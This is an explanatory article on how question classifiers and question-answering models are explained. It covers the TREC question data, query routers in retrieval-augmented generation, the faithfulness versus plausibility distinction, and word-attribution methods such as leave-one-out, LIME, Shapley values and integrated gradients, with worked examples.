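# Explaining Question Classifiers and Question-Answering Models

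## What do question classifiers and question-answering models do, and what counts as explaining them?

A question classifier assigns a question to a category, usually the type of answer expected, such as a person, place, number or definition. A question-answering model produces the answer. For some years, question classifiers were components of question-answering models, and both are now part of larger systems built around language models. Explaining either one means giving a person an account of why it produced a particular output for a particular input. These accounts range from a score for each word to paragraphs of written reasoning. Most of the difficulty arises because an account can convince its reader without being true of the model.

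### Sorting questions by the answer they ask for

The standard data for the task date from 2002, when Li and Roth, in *Learning Question Classifiers*, trained a classifier for the question-answering competition of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Entrants had to find answers of at most 50 bytes in five gigabytes of documents. Li and Roth took most of their questions from a published collection and from TREC itself, added about 500 to fill rare categories, and labelled them all by hand. The data set is called both TREC and UIUC, after their university, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The *Dataset Card for "trec"* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data and models, lists 5,452 training questions (Li and Roth round this to 5,500) and 500 test questions. Each question has one of 6 coarse labels and one of 50 fine labels. The examples below come from another copy of the data,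 Hugging Face's *TREC QC*, and the test counts come from Li and Roth.

| Coarse class | Fine classes | Test questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | 2 | 9 | What does the abbreviation AIDS stand for? |
| Entity | 22 | 94 | What's the term for a young fox? |
| Description | 4 | 138 | Why do people get calluses? |
| Human | 4 | 65 | Who killed Gandhi? |
| Location | 5 | 81 | What country's capital is Tirana? |
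| Numeric value | 13 | 113 | When did CNN begin broadcasting? |

The label narrowed the search. Given "What Canadian city has the largest population?", a system with the label "city" can ignore every candidate that is not a city. Metzler and Croft (2004) describe the usual sequence in *Analysis of Statistical Question Classification for Fact-based Questions*. The system classifies the question, retrieves passages, tags the names of people, places and organisations in them, and discards candidates of the wrong type. If the label is wrong, they write, there is "little hope" of a right answer. The label also helped the system choose a strategy. For "What is a prism?" a system can search for sentences that begin "A prism is", a template that Li and Roth give in a longer version of their paper.

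The first word of some questions indicates the type of answer they need. The answer to a "who" question is nearly always a person or a group. The word "what" provides almost no such information, and Metzler and Croft list "what" questions from TREC with 23 different answer types. For example, "What is the tallest mountain?" and "What is the tallest building in Japan?" have nearly identical syntax, but the labelling scheme they used classifies the first answer as a location and the second as a facility because of a single noun. Question classification is well suited to the study of explanations because a person can usually point to the word that should determine the label, then check whether the model used it.

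The data have flaws, and an explanation can inherit them. The answer to "What do bats eat?" could be classed as a food, a plant or an animal. Li and Roth let their classifier output up to five labels for this reason, but their annotators still had to pick one. "What is the nickname for the state of Mississippi?" is labeled "state", although the fine class for equivalent terms would fit at least as well. The test set is also unbalanced, with requests for a definition making up 123 of its 500 questions. Eight of the fifty fine classes do not occur in it, so a high score on the fine labels is no evidence about those eight.

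Li and Roth's first classifier already ranked the correct coarse label first for 91.0% of the test questions and the correct fine label first for 84.2%. In *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams*, Xu, Jansen and colleagues (2019) reached 96.2% and 92.0% with BERT, an early transformer language model, while the best set of handwritten rules in their comparison reached 97.2% on the fine labels. They attribute the near-perfect results partly to the questions, which average nine words and follow regular patterns. Even a model that only weighs how often words occur gets 94.8% on the coarse labels. The questions are therefore of little use now for comparing classifiers, but they are still useful for testing explanations because they are short and the expected reasons are fairly obvious.

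Xu and colleagues also broadened the idea of a question type by labelling 7,787 school science questions using 406 problem domains. For example, they labelled a question about how a golf ball's measurable properties would change if someone moved it from Earth to the Moon as "gravitational pull". Giving predicted labels to an answering model raised its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and perfect labels could have raised it by up to 10 points.

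### Question classifiers as routers

A language model that writes its answer directly has little need for a separate component to determine that "who" calls for a person. Question classifiers now have a different use, at the step before retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems route each query by deciding whether to search, how much to search, and which model should write the answer.

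The categories vary with the system. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) has four. The simplest is for "obvious" questions, such as the capital of France, which a language model answers without a search. The most complex is for questions that need several steps of reasoning, which go to the strongest model available. In *Learning to Route* (2025), the categories are sources of information: the language model's general knowledge, tables, documents, or tables and documents together. *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2026) has only two categories, simple and complex. Its team trained a small statistical classifier on 175,850 queries but used a prompted language model instead, partly because they could change what counted as "complex" by editing the prompt.

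Two papers from 2026 also report high accuracies, which may partly reflect the questions they used. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* reports a classifier that separates comparison questions from all others with 99% to 100% accuracy on three data sets. The 100% score comes from a sample of 200 questions that contained no comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the classifier can recognize one. Most of the few errors on the other two sets were questions that mention two entities without comparing them. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, Bansal and Agarwal sorted 7,727 queries into factual, reasoning and summarization questions. A classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the best one built on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). They suspect that this accuracy comes mostly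 from giveaway words such as "summarize" and "compare". Their estimate that routing saves 28.1% of the cost comes from a simulation in which they didn't run the retrieval or check the answers.

Sometimes the right route does not depend on the question's wording. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which holds about 240,000 articles. The system can search with the user's own words or first have a language model rewrite or expand them. Hussain and Nielbo trained several kinds of routers to predict from the query which method would do best, and all of them failed on real users' queries. The best classifier sent over 90% of 5,000 fresh queries to the most expensive method, although a plain search would have found sources for roughly seven in ten. Whether a search succeeds depends on what is in the encyclopedia,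 so they settled on running the plain search first and calling the language model only when it found nothing. This limits what explaining the router can achieve, because scoring every word of a query could describe the router perfectly and still not show why its decision was bad.

### From picking a phrase to writing an answer

Question answering covers several tasks that differ in what the model receives and what it may output. A question's context is the passage, table, image or set of documents that comes with it.

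In the simplest form of question answering, the answer is a span, a run of words copied from a passage. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reproduces an example in which someone asks who sang the theme song from *From Russia with Love*. According to the passage, Lionel Bart composed the song and Matt Monro sang it, so the model has to select "Matt Monro". A model that selected "Lionel Bart" would still have found the right sentence, so highlighting that sentence would not reveal the error.

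The context can also be a table or an image. Given a table of lakes with their depths and countries, a model asked "How many of the Swiss lakes are deeper than 200 metres?" must filter rows and count, because no cell contains the answer. For an image, the question might be "What is the woman on the left holding?" A model can often guess well from the question alone, since people in photographs tend to hold phones and cups.

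A multi-hop question is meant to require two or more facts to answer. For example, answering "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" might involve one document that names the architect as Jørn Utzon and another that gives his birthplace as Copenhagen. A model might still answer "Copenhagen" without using both facts. Annotators of multi-hop datasets often mark the sentences needed to answer each question, and researchers call these sentences supporting facts.

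The last kind of system is a language model that writes a free-form answer using retrieved documents. For example, a customer asks whether a dishwasher's warranty covers a flood, the system fetches four pages from the manufacturer's site, and the model writes a paragraph with a link or two. Much of the question answering people now use works this way, and it is the hardest kind to explain. A classifier trained on the TREC data takes about ten words of input and chooses one of at most fifty labels, whereas a written answer is a long series of word choices, each of which may depend on the question, any of the retrieved pages, the words written so far, or what the model learned in training. Before explaining such an answer, someone has to decide which part of it needs explaining.

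### The forms an explanation can take

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) distinguishes research on what information a language model encodes from research on why it made a given prediction. Knowing what a model encodes isn't enough to explain its prediction, since a model can encode the grammar of a sentence without using it. The explanations that follow all address why a model made a given prediction.

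A word attribution scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For "What is the tallest mountain?", most of the weight would ideally fall on "mountain". Among the best known of the many ways to compute these scores is integrated gradients, which uses the model's derivatives. A highlight is a subset of the input, either words or whole sentences, offered as the reason for the output. It is cruder than a word attribution but easier to read. Many papers use the older term "rationale", but Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests an intention that a model may not have. A good highlight is short and would be enough for the prediction without the rest of the text. Some researchers also require it to include all the supporting evidence.

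Explanation by similar examples uses material from outside the input. For the mountain question, a system might show the training question "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?", labeled "other location", as a case that the model treats similarly. People find this natural, though they have to work out how the two questions are alike.

Free-text explanations can use any words, so they can state facts that aren't in the input. A language model may write one after its answer, as a justification, or before it, as a chain of thought. It may also cite a source for a statement, which the reader can open to check the claim. The citation doesn't establish that the model got the claim from that source.

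Structured proofs constrain the text of an explanation, often to a chain of facts that leads to the answer. For the golf ball, the chain might be: weight is the pull of gravity on an object; gravity is weaker on the Moon; moving an object does not change its mass; so the weight changes and the mass does not. WorldTree, a collection of school science questions with explanations of this sort, uses an average of 6.3 facts per question, by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count. A reader can check such a proof line by line. A valid proof shows that the answer follows from the facts, but a model may have reached the answer another way.

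### Faithfulness and plausibility

That last worry applies to every form on the list. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have one property without the other.

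Suppose a toy question classifier outputs "location" if the question ends with the name of a country, and "human" otherwise. It correctly labels "What is the tallest mountain in Peru?" as "location". Highlighting "mountain" to explain this decision would be plausible, because anyone would accept that a mountain is a place, but unfaithful, because the rule doesn't use that word. Highlighting "Peru" would be faithful, since the rule relies on it. But readers would find that explanation implausible, because a country name at the end of a question is little indication of what type of answer is needed.

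The toy classifier labels the first question correctly, but it also outputs "location" for "Who is the richest woman in Peru?", which is wrong. A reader who had seen "Peru" marked in the first question could have predicted this error, while one who had seen "mountain" marked would have concluded that the classifier goes by the meaning of the main noun and trusted it with the second question.

The gap matters more when the answer may be wrong. A false account of how the model reached its answer does limited harm if the reader already knows the answer is right, but a reader who doesn't know will treat the explanation as evidence about whether to believe the answer. A method that can produce a persuasive explanation for any output will also produce one for bad outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation,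 and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model relied on race or gender and an unfaithful explanation hid it.

Wrong answers also undermine the most obvious way to check explanations, which is comparing them with what people would highlight. The data sets that Wiegreffe and Marasović review contain human justifications for the correct label, so when a model outputs a different label, there is no human highlight to compare with. A faithful explanation of the wrong label should also differ from the human justification for the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made reference answers at all, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

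Users care about catching errors, and an explanation can help them do so without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People using it would get better at spotting errors, because wrong answers come with silly-looking explanations, yet the marks have nothing to do with how the model works. This suggests that usefulness is worth measuring but cannot stand in for faithfulness. The system would also stop being useful if the link between silly marks and wrong answers broke.

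Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation that a person can understand leaves out most of what a large model computes, so a critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for judgments of how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input. A method might do well on movie reviews and badly on question answering.

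The two properties are harder to keep apart in language models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the size and design of these models make the old tension worse, since a convincing explanation can miss what happened inside the model. A model that writes a fluent wrong answer can also write a fluent justification for it. If the system uses retrieval, the error can also start in more places. The router may have skipped a needed search, the search may have returned the wrong pages, or the model may have ignored the right ones. Tang and colleagues note that a bad routing decision still returns an answer, but a weaker one, "with no trace of where it was lost".

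## Which words make a question classifier choose its label?

Word attributions are the usual way to explain a question classifier. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for computing them, divides the methods into two families. Perturbation methods, such as leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values, change the question and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods, such as integrated gradients, use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which measure the effect of a vanishingly small change.

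These methods can disagree about even a very simple classifier. Suppose a classifier responds only to the words "how" and "many", and has the following confidence that a question asks for a number:

| Words present | Confidence in "number" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "how" | 0.3 |
| "many" | 0.4 |
| "how" and "many" | 0.9 |

Adding "how" and "many" together to an empty question raises the classifier's confidence by 0.8. "How" alone adds 0.2 and "many" alone adds 0.3, so the remaining 0.3 appears only when the two words occur together. The methods differ mainly in how they handle this 0.3.

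### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, is the simplest method. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) describes a version in which a program replaces one piece of the text at a time with a neutral token and scores that piece by the resulting drop in probability. In the example, removing "how" lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, so "how" scores 0.5, and removing "many" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3, so "many" scores 0.6. The scores add up to 1.1, although the total change is only 0.8, because both scores include the shared 0.3.

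The scores are instead too low when two words give the classifier the same information. In "When, and in what year, did the school open?", either "when" or "year" might be enough for a classifier to label the answer a date. If the program removes only one, the classifier's confidence hardly changes because the other remains, so both words score about zero and appear not to matter.

The altered question may also be unlike anything in the training data. "Many townships have a population above 50?" is not normal English, and the model's confidence may fall partly for that reason. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise the same concern about altered images. They could not think of an experiment that would separate the side effects of altering an input from faults in the model or in the attribution method.

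### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes several words at once. For the sentence "I hate this movie", an example from *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020), LIME would also run the model on "hate this movie", "hate movie" and other shortened copies. It then fits a simple model to the results, in which each word present adds a fixed amount, its score, to the output. Copies closer to the original usually count more in the fit.

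The "how many" classifier has only four possible copies. If they all count equally, the best fit gives "how" 0.35 and "many" 0.45. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives 0.40 and 0.50. Each result is correct for its weighting, and nothing about the classifier determines which weighting to use. The second pair adds up to 0.9, although the actual change was 0.8, because a sum of separate word effects cannot reproduce an effect that needs both words.

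LIME is easy to apply because it needs no access to the inside of the model, but it has to run the model on many altered copies of each question. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that a very confident classifier may give nearly the same output for every copy close to the original, and LIME's copies may not differ enough from the original to show where the output changes.

### Shapley values

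Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) recounts, Lundberg and Lee brought several explanation methods, including LIME, into this framework under the name SHAP. The players are the words, and the payoff is the model's output. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

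where $N$ is the set of all words in the question, $S$ is any subset without word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The bracket is what the word adds to that subset. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of adding the words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. A Shapley value is therefore the average of what a word adds, over every order in which the words could arrive.

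Two words can be added in two orders. If "how" comes first, it adds 0.2 and "many" then adds 0.6. If "many" comes first, it adds 0.3 and "how" then adds 0.5. The average for "how" is (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35, and the average for "many" is (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45. These add up to 0.8 because each word gets half of the shared 0.3.

The scores always add up in this way, but they take a lot of computation. A question of ten words has 1,024 subsets. The longest TREC question used in *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) has 37 words, which gives about 137 billion subsets. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values. Many of the subsets are also strange texts, such as "have above 50", so unnatural inputs are at least as much of a problem as they are for leave-one-out.

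### Integrated gradients

A program with access to a network's internals can compute the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the gradient can miss an input's contribution, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which would imply that the input contributed nothing, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Similarly, when a classifier is already nearly certain, small changes to the decisive word barely affect the output.

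Their remedy is to average the gradient over the whole route from an uninformative baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's confidence in the label, $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

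A word enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. The baseline for text is usually all zeros, so the method in effect fades in every word of the question at the same rate. It scores each number in an embedding separately, and adding up the scores for one word's numbers gives the score for the word. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

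Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral.

Applying this to "how many" requires a confidence for words that are only partly present. One formula that matches the table is $F = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3ab$, where $a$ and $b$ go from 0 to 1 as "how" and "many" go from absent to fully present. Both equal $\alpha$ along the straight route. The gradient for "how" is then $0.2 + 0.3\alpha$, which averages 0.35, and the gradient for "many" is $0.3 + 0.3\alpha$, which averages 0.45. These averages are again the Shapley values. Approximating them with a 20-step sum gives 0.3575 and 0.4575, which together exceed the correct total by less than 2%. A single step uses only the gradient at the full question and gives 0.5 and 0.6, the same as leave-one-out.

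### What the axioms settle

Since experiments couldn't tell them which method was right, Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this test, as the flat function shows.
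- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently their designers built them. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, fails this one.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Leave-one-out fails it in the "how many" example.

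Integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms. If the scores don't add up as completeness requires, the program has used too few steps. With some further conditions, only methods that follow a path from baseline to input satisfy the axioms, and the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally. But this uniqueness result covers only methods that use a single path. Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms and can give different scores from integrated gradients.

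Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output, and integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit. Shapley values give each number 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0 and whichever is raised second produces the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Zhuo and Ge, however, consider a similar result contrary to intuition. For $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ with an input of (3, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives $x_2$ no credit.

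For questions, the Shapley answer seems more natural. A word is either in a question or not, so it makes sense to ask what happens without it, but not what happens when it is 40% present. Integrated gradients nevertheless depends on how the network responds to such fractional inputs. Replacing $0.3ab$ with $0.3a^2b$ in the formula above leaves all four confidences in the table unchanged, because 0 and 1 stay the same when squared. The Shapley values stay at 0.35 and 0.45, but integrated gradients now gives 0.40 to both words. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every real question and still get different scores from integrated gradients. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including fractional ones.

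Several variants are designed to reduce this problem. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes one that scores each word separately, using a baseline in which only that word is replaced with a mask token. Another uses a bent path instead of a straight line, on the grounds that points on the line do not represent real text.

The axioms do not determine the baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output. They found that an all-zero embedding works well, though they admit it is not a valid text. They think it works because training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings. But a question classifier's confidences usually add up to 1 even for an empty question, so they cannot all be near zero. With six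 labels, at least one confidence must be a sixth or more. If the classifier labels an empty question "number" with a confidence of 0.7, the word scores explain only the change from 0.7.

### Trigger words in questions about tables

Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on a question classifier, hoping to find new rules for hand-written grammars. Such rules look for trigger phrases, such as "when" at the start of a question that asks for a date. The researchers trained a convolutional network on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, to predict answer types such as numbers, dates, text strings and yes/no. They then attributed its predictions to the words in each question, using the all-zero embedding as the baseline.

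They present nine questions with the words coloured by score. Most of the high-scoring words match familiar rules, such as "how many" for a number. In "what is the total number of points scored?", "total number" scored highly, and they propose it as a new rule for numeric answers. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the network correctly predicted a yes/no answer, but "charles" was among the words that counted towards it, which they describe as an undesirable correlation.

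If the computation was accurate, the score for "charles" means that, for this question, part of the network's rise in yes/no confidence between the zero baseline and the full question came through the embedding of that word. A person reading the question would probably never have suspected this. It shows what word attribution can add to an accuracy figure, since the prediction was right and no test score would have revealed the problem.

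The attribution to "charles" doesn't establish that the network needed the word to choose yes/no. The question also begins with "did", which might have been enough on its own, and replacing "charles" with "michael" would have been a simple way to find out. The attribution also doesn't show that "charles" pushes other questions toward yes/no. Testing that would mean putting the name into questions of other types, such as "how many points did charles oakley score?", and checking whether the confidence in yes/no rises. The source of the association is also a guess until someone counts how many training questions with "charles" in them were yes/no questions. Sundararajan and colleagues report none of these tests.

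Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, distinguish local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which should hold for all or most inputs. A coloured question is a local explanation, while a grammar rule such as "total number" is a global claim. That rule is very likely a good one, but our confidence in it comes mostly from knowing English.

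Word scores also can't show that two words work as a phrase. In the table's classifier, "how" and "many" reinforce each other. A classifier in which "how" always adds 0.35 and "many" always adds 0.45, whatever the other words are, would get the same scores. Readers who see both words highlighted will naturally supply the phrase "how many" themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

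### Changing the path and the baseline

Zhuo and Ge changed both the path and the baseline. Their method, IG², explains why a question got its label rather than another one. It picks a reference question with a different label, then adjusts the original question's embeddings in small steps to make the network's internal representation of them more like that of the reference. These steps form the path, and their end point is the baseline. The method adds up gradients along this path and averages the result over several references.

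They tested it on the six coarse TREC labels with a convolutional classifier. To compare methods, they added words to a blank input, from highest score to lowest, and measured how fast the model's confidence rose. They also deleted words from the full question in the same order and measured how fast confidence fell. The figures below are the areas under these two confidence curves.

| Method | Adding words (higher is better) | Deleting words (lower is better) |
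|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.909 | 0.189 |
| DeepSHAP, a fast estimate of Shapley values | 0.933 | 0.170 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.937 | 0.159 |
| Guided IG, which uses a different path | 0.938 | 0.156 |
| Expected IG, which uses real examples as baselines | 0.940 | 0.141 |
| IG² | 0.942 | 0.140 |

IG² scores best of these on both measures, but it beats Expected IG by only 0.002 and 0.001, and the table gives no margins of error. Using real examples as baselines already gives nearly all of the improvement in the deletion figures, so there is little sign that the new path helps on these questions. IG² also takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long to run as ordinary integrated gradients. Its advantage was larger on photographs, where it scored 0.656 on the adding test and Expected IG scored 0.557. Zhuo and Ge note that KernelSHAP is competitive with the path methods on TREC because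 the questions have so few words.

Zhuo and Ge also use examples to argue for IG². The question "What was the name of the Protestant revolt against the supremacy of the ..." has the label "entity". Integrated gradients gives its highest scores to "what" and "against", while IG² gives its highest scores to "revolt" and "name". Zhuo and Ge call the first result inaccurate because "what" and "against" do not determine the class. They don't in English, but the network may still rely on them. A convolutional classifier trained on a few thousand questions could easily have learned to associate "what" with "entity", and then a high score for "what" would be faithful. The TREC data contain no human markings of the important words, and such markings could only have been used to measure plausibility.

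The more useful result is that the scores change with the reference. Most references highlight "revolt", because replacing it with "country" or "leader" would turn the question into one about a location or a person. References about people and places do not highlight "name", since people and places have names too. This suggests that the two methods disagree partly because integrated gradients compares the question with a blank, while IG² compares it with questions of other types.

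The change also creates a theoretical problem, because IG² uses the network's internal representation and could therefore give different scores to two networks with identical outputs. Zhuo and Ge keep implementation invariance by redefining it to count networks as equivalent only if their representations also match.

### Short word sequences in convolutional classifiers

Both experiments used convolutional networks, whose structure permits a more direct approach. Each filter responds to a pattern in a short sequence of words, typically one to three. The filter slides along the question and produces a number at each position, and a step called max-pooling keeps only the filter's highest number. Every number that reaches the final layers therefore comes from an identifiable sequence, and a program can trace the label back to these sequences.

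Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, traced the labels chosen by a TREC classifier with 89.5% accuracy back to words in the question. For "how long would it take to get from earth to mars?", the network was over 99% confident in "number", which they traced to "how long". They searched the training data for questions that fit the same pattern and found "how long would it take for a $ savings bond to mature?". They also traced the labels that the network rejected, and found that its small remaining confidence in "entity" came partly from "it take", which matched "what does it take to become a lawyer?".

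Showing the training question next to the pattern gives a reader some idea of where the pattern might have come from. However, the search only finds questions that look like plausible sources. To show that the network learned the pattern from a particular question, Cheng and colleagues would have had to remove that question, retrain the network and see what changed, but they offer only case studies.

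Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze ask which word sequences the label depends on. They score each sequence by its contribution to the label, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They then switch off sequences by setting the outputs of the corresponding filters to zero, and check whether the label changes. A set of sequences is sufficient if the label stays the same when all the other sequences that support it are switched off. A sequence is necessary if switching it off changes the label.

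For "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", several sequences favoured "number", including "denver" and "from denver", but "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient. In "When did Hawaii become a state?", "when did" was both sufficient and necessary. In "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient but no sequence was necessary. The network would still have chosen "number" without "how tall", so the remaining sequences were also sufficient. An explanation that highlights only "how tall" would be correct but incomplete, and would mislead someone who expected the label to change without it.

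"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than it seems. The sequences that count against the label stay on during the test, which makes it stricter. But the program switches off filters without changing the text, so the result doesn't show what the network would do with "how far is" as the entire input, where the filters would pick out different sequences. The advantage is that the network never has to process ungrammatical text.

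This tracing also provides a rare check on LIME. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze compared the two methods on two sentences, and the results mostly agreed. But in a sentence from a review, LIME gave a small score to the word "can", which no filter had selected. They conclude that the word had no effect on the output. LIME may have scored it because removing a word puts its neighbours side by side, creating sequences that were not in the original.

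The same paper reports a kind of follow-up test that was never done for "charles". A sentiment classifier labelled "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and the analysis pointed to "not". Changing the rest of the sentence left the label negative, but removing "not" made it positive. This shows that the label depended on "not", although the test covers only one word in one family of sentences.

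The best question classifier in this work reached only 84.5% on the coarse labels, well below what Xu and colleagues got from weighted word counts. The explanations may be accurate for these networks, but we may learn little from them about better ones. The method also currently works only where max-pooling picks out individual sequences.

### Recent work on question, intent and query classifiers

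Little work from 2025 or 2026 explains question classifiers of the TREC kind. The closest work is on intent classifiers, which chatbots use to decide what a user wants. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, also note how little research there is and attribute this to a lack of data for evaluating explanations. In one of their examples, the request "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver" is about meals, but a model labels it as a question about airlines because "airline" is a frequent word and a frequent label in the training data.

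To create a reference, they had a program mark the main verb or other predicate of each request, along with certain words that depend on it. In "Where can I watch the television show The Private Affairs of Bel Ami?", it marks "watch television show". The program processed about 21,000 requests from two data sets, ATIS (air travel) and SNIPS (seven intents from several domains). Three language experts who saw only the marked words chose the right intent for 96.3% of a sample from ATIS and 97.8% of a sample from SNIPS.

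Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya then used LIME and integrated gradients to score how much each word influenced several classifiers. Models that classified well often did badly on both plausibility and faithfulness. Training the models to concentrate on the marked words improved agreement with the markings by 3 to 4%. The plausibility result is hard to interpret because the markings come from a rule about grammar. The experts' success shows that a person can identify the intent from the marked words, but a classifier that reaches the right intent from other words will score badly on plausibility even if LIME describes it perfectly.

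Recent papers on word attribution are mostly about other kinds of text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a classifier of toxic comments and found that integrated gradients spread its scores over more words than SHAP did, which made it harder to see what had driven the prediction. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) scored the words in search queries to explain why a query matched a document. These results suggest that the choice of method still matters for newer models, but they do not show which words a question classifier uses.

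Researchers studying query routers have tended to ask instead how much information a router needs. The success of word counts in Bansal and Agarwal's comparison shows that surface words are enough to sort their queries, but it doesn't show that a neural router relies on those words.

*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that chooses which language model should answer a query. It replaces the neural encoder with 128 text patterns that measure surface properties such as punctuation, capitalization and formal notation. The router reached 76.43% average accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 76.41% for the best neural encoder and 73.50% for always using the best single model. Anyone can read a pattern to see which parts of a query it responds to, so this doesn't have to be estimated. The final decision is harder to follow because the router uses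 a large collection of randomized decision trees to combine the 128 values.

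## Can a question classifier be built so that its reasons are readable?

Word attribution methods are meant to recover a classifier's reasons after it has chosen a label, but they can disagree even about a classifier that responds to only two words. Some researchers have avoided this problem by building question classifiers from readable parts, such as handwritten rules, weights on ordinary words, or comparisons with stored questions. Several of these classifiers are accurate, but in most of the classifiers the readable part leaves out something that affects the label, so a person can read it correctly and still misunderstand the decision.

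### Handwritten rules

*High Accuracy Rule-based Question Classification using Question Syntax and Semantics* (Tayyar Madabushi and Lee, 2016) presents the handwritten rules that scored highest in Xu and colleagues' comparison, with 97.2% on the fine labels. One rule assigns a question to the class of individual people if its question word is "what" and its main noun is an occupation. The occupations come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Its entry for "occupation" covers 283 words, so this one rule handles many questions.

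Finding the main noun takes more work. Given "Name of actress from England in the movie 'The Titanic' is what?", the program first rewrites the question in the usual word order. Separate software then parses it, and the classifier copies the parts it needs into a fixed template with slots for the question word, the verbs and the noun phrases. The head of the main noun phrase is "name", which is little help, so another rule moves past "of" to "actress". Further rules determine when to do this, because in a question about the quantity of American soldiers still missing from the Vietnam War, the classifier needs to keep "quantity".

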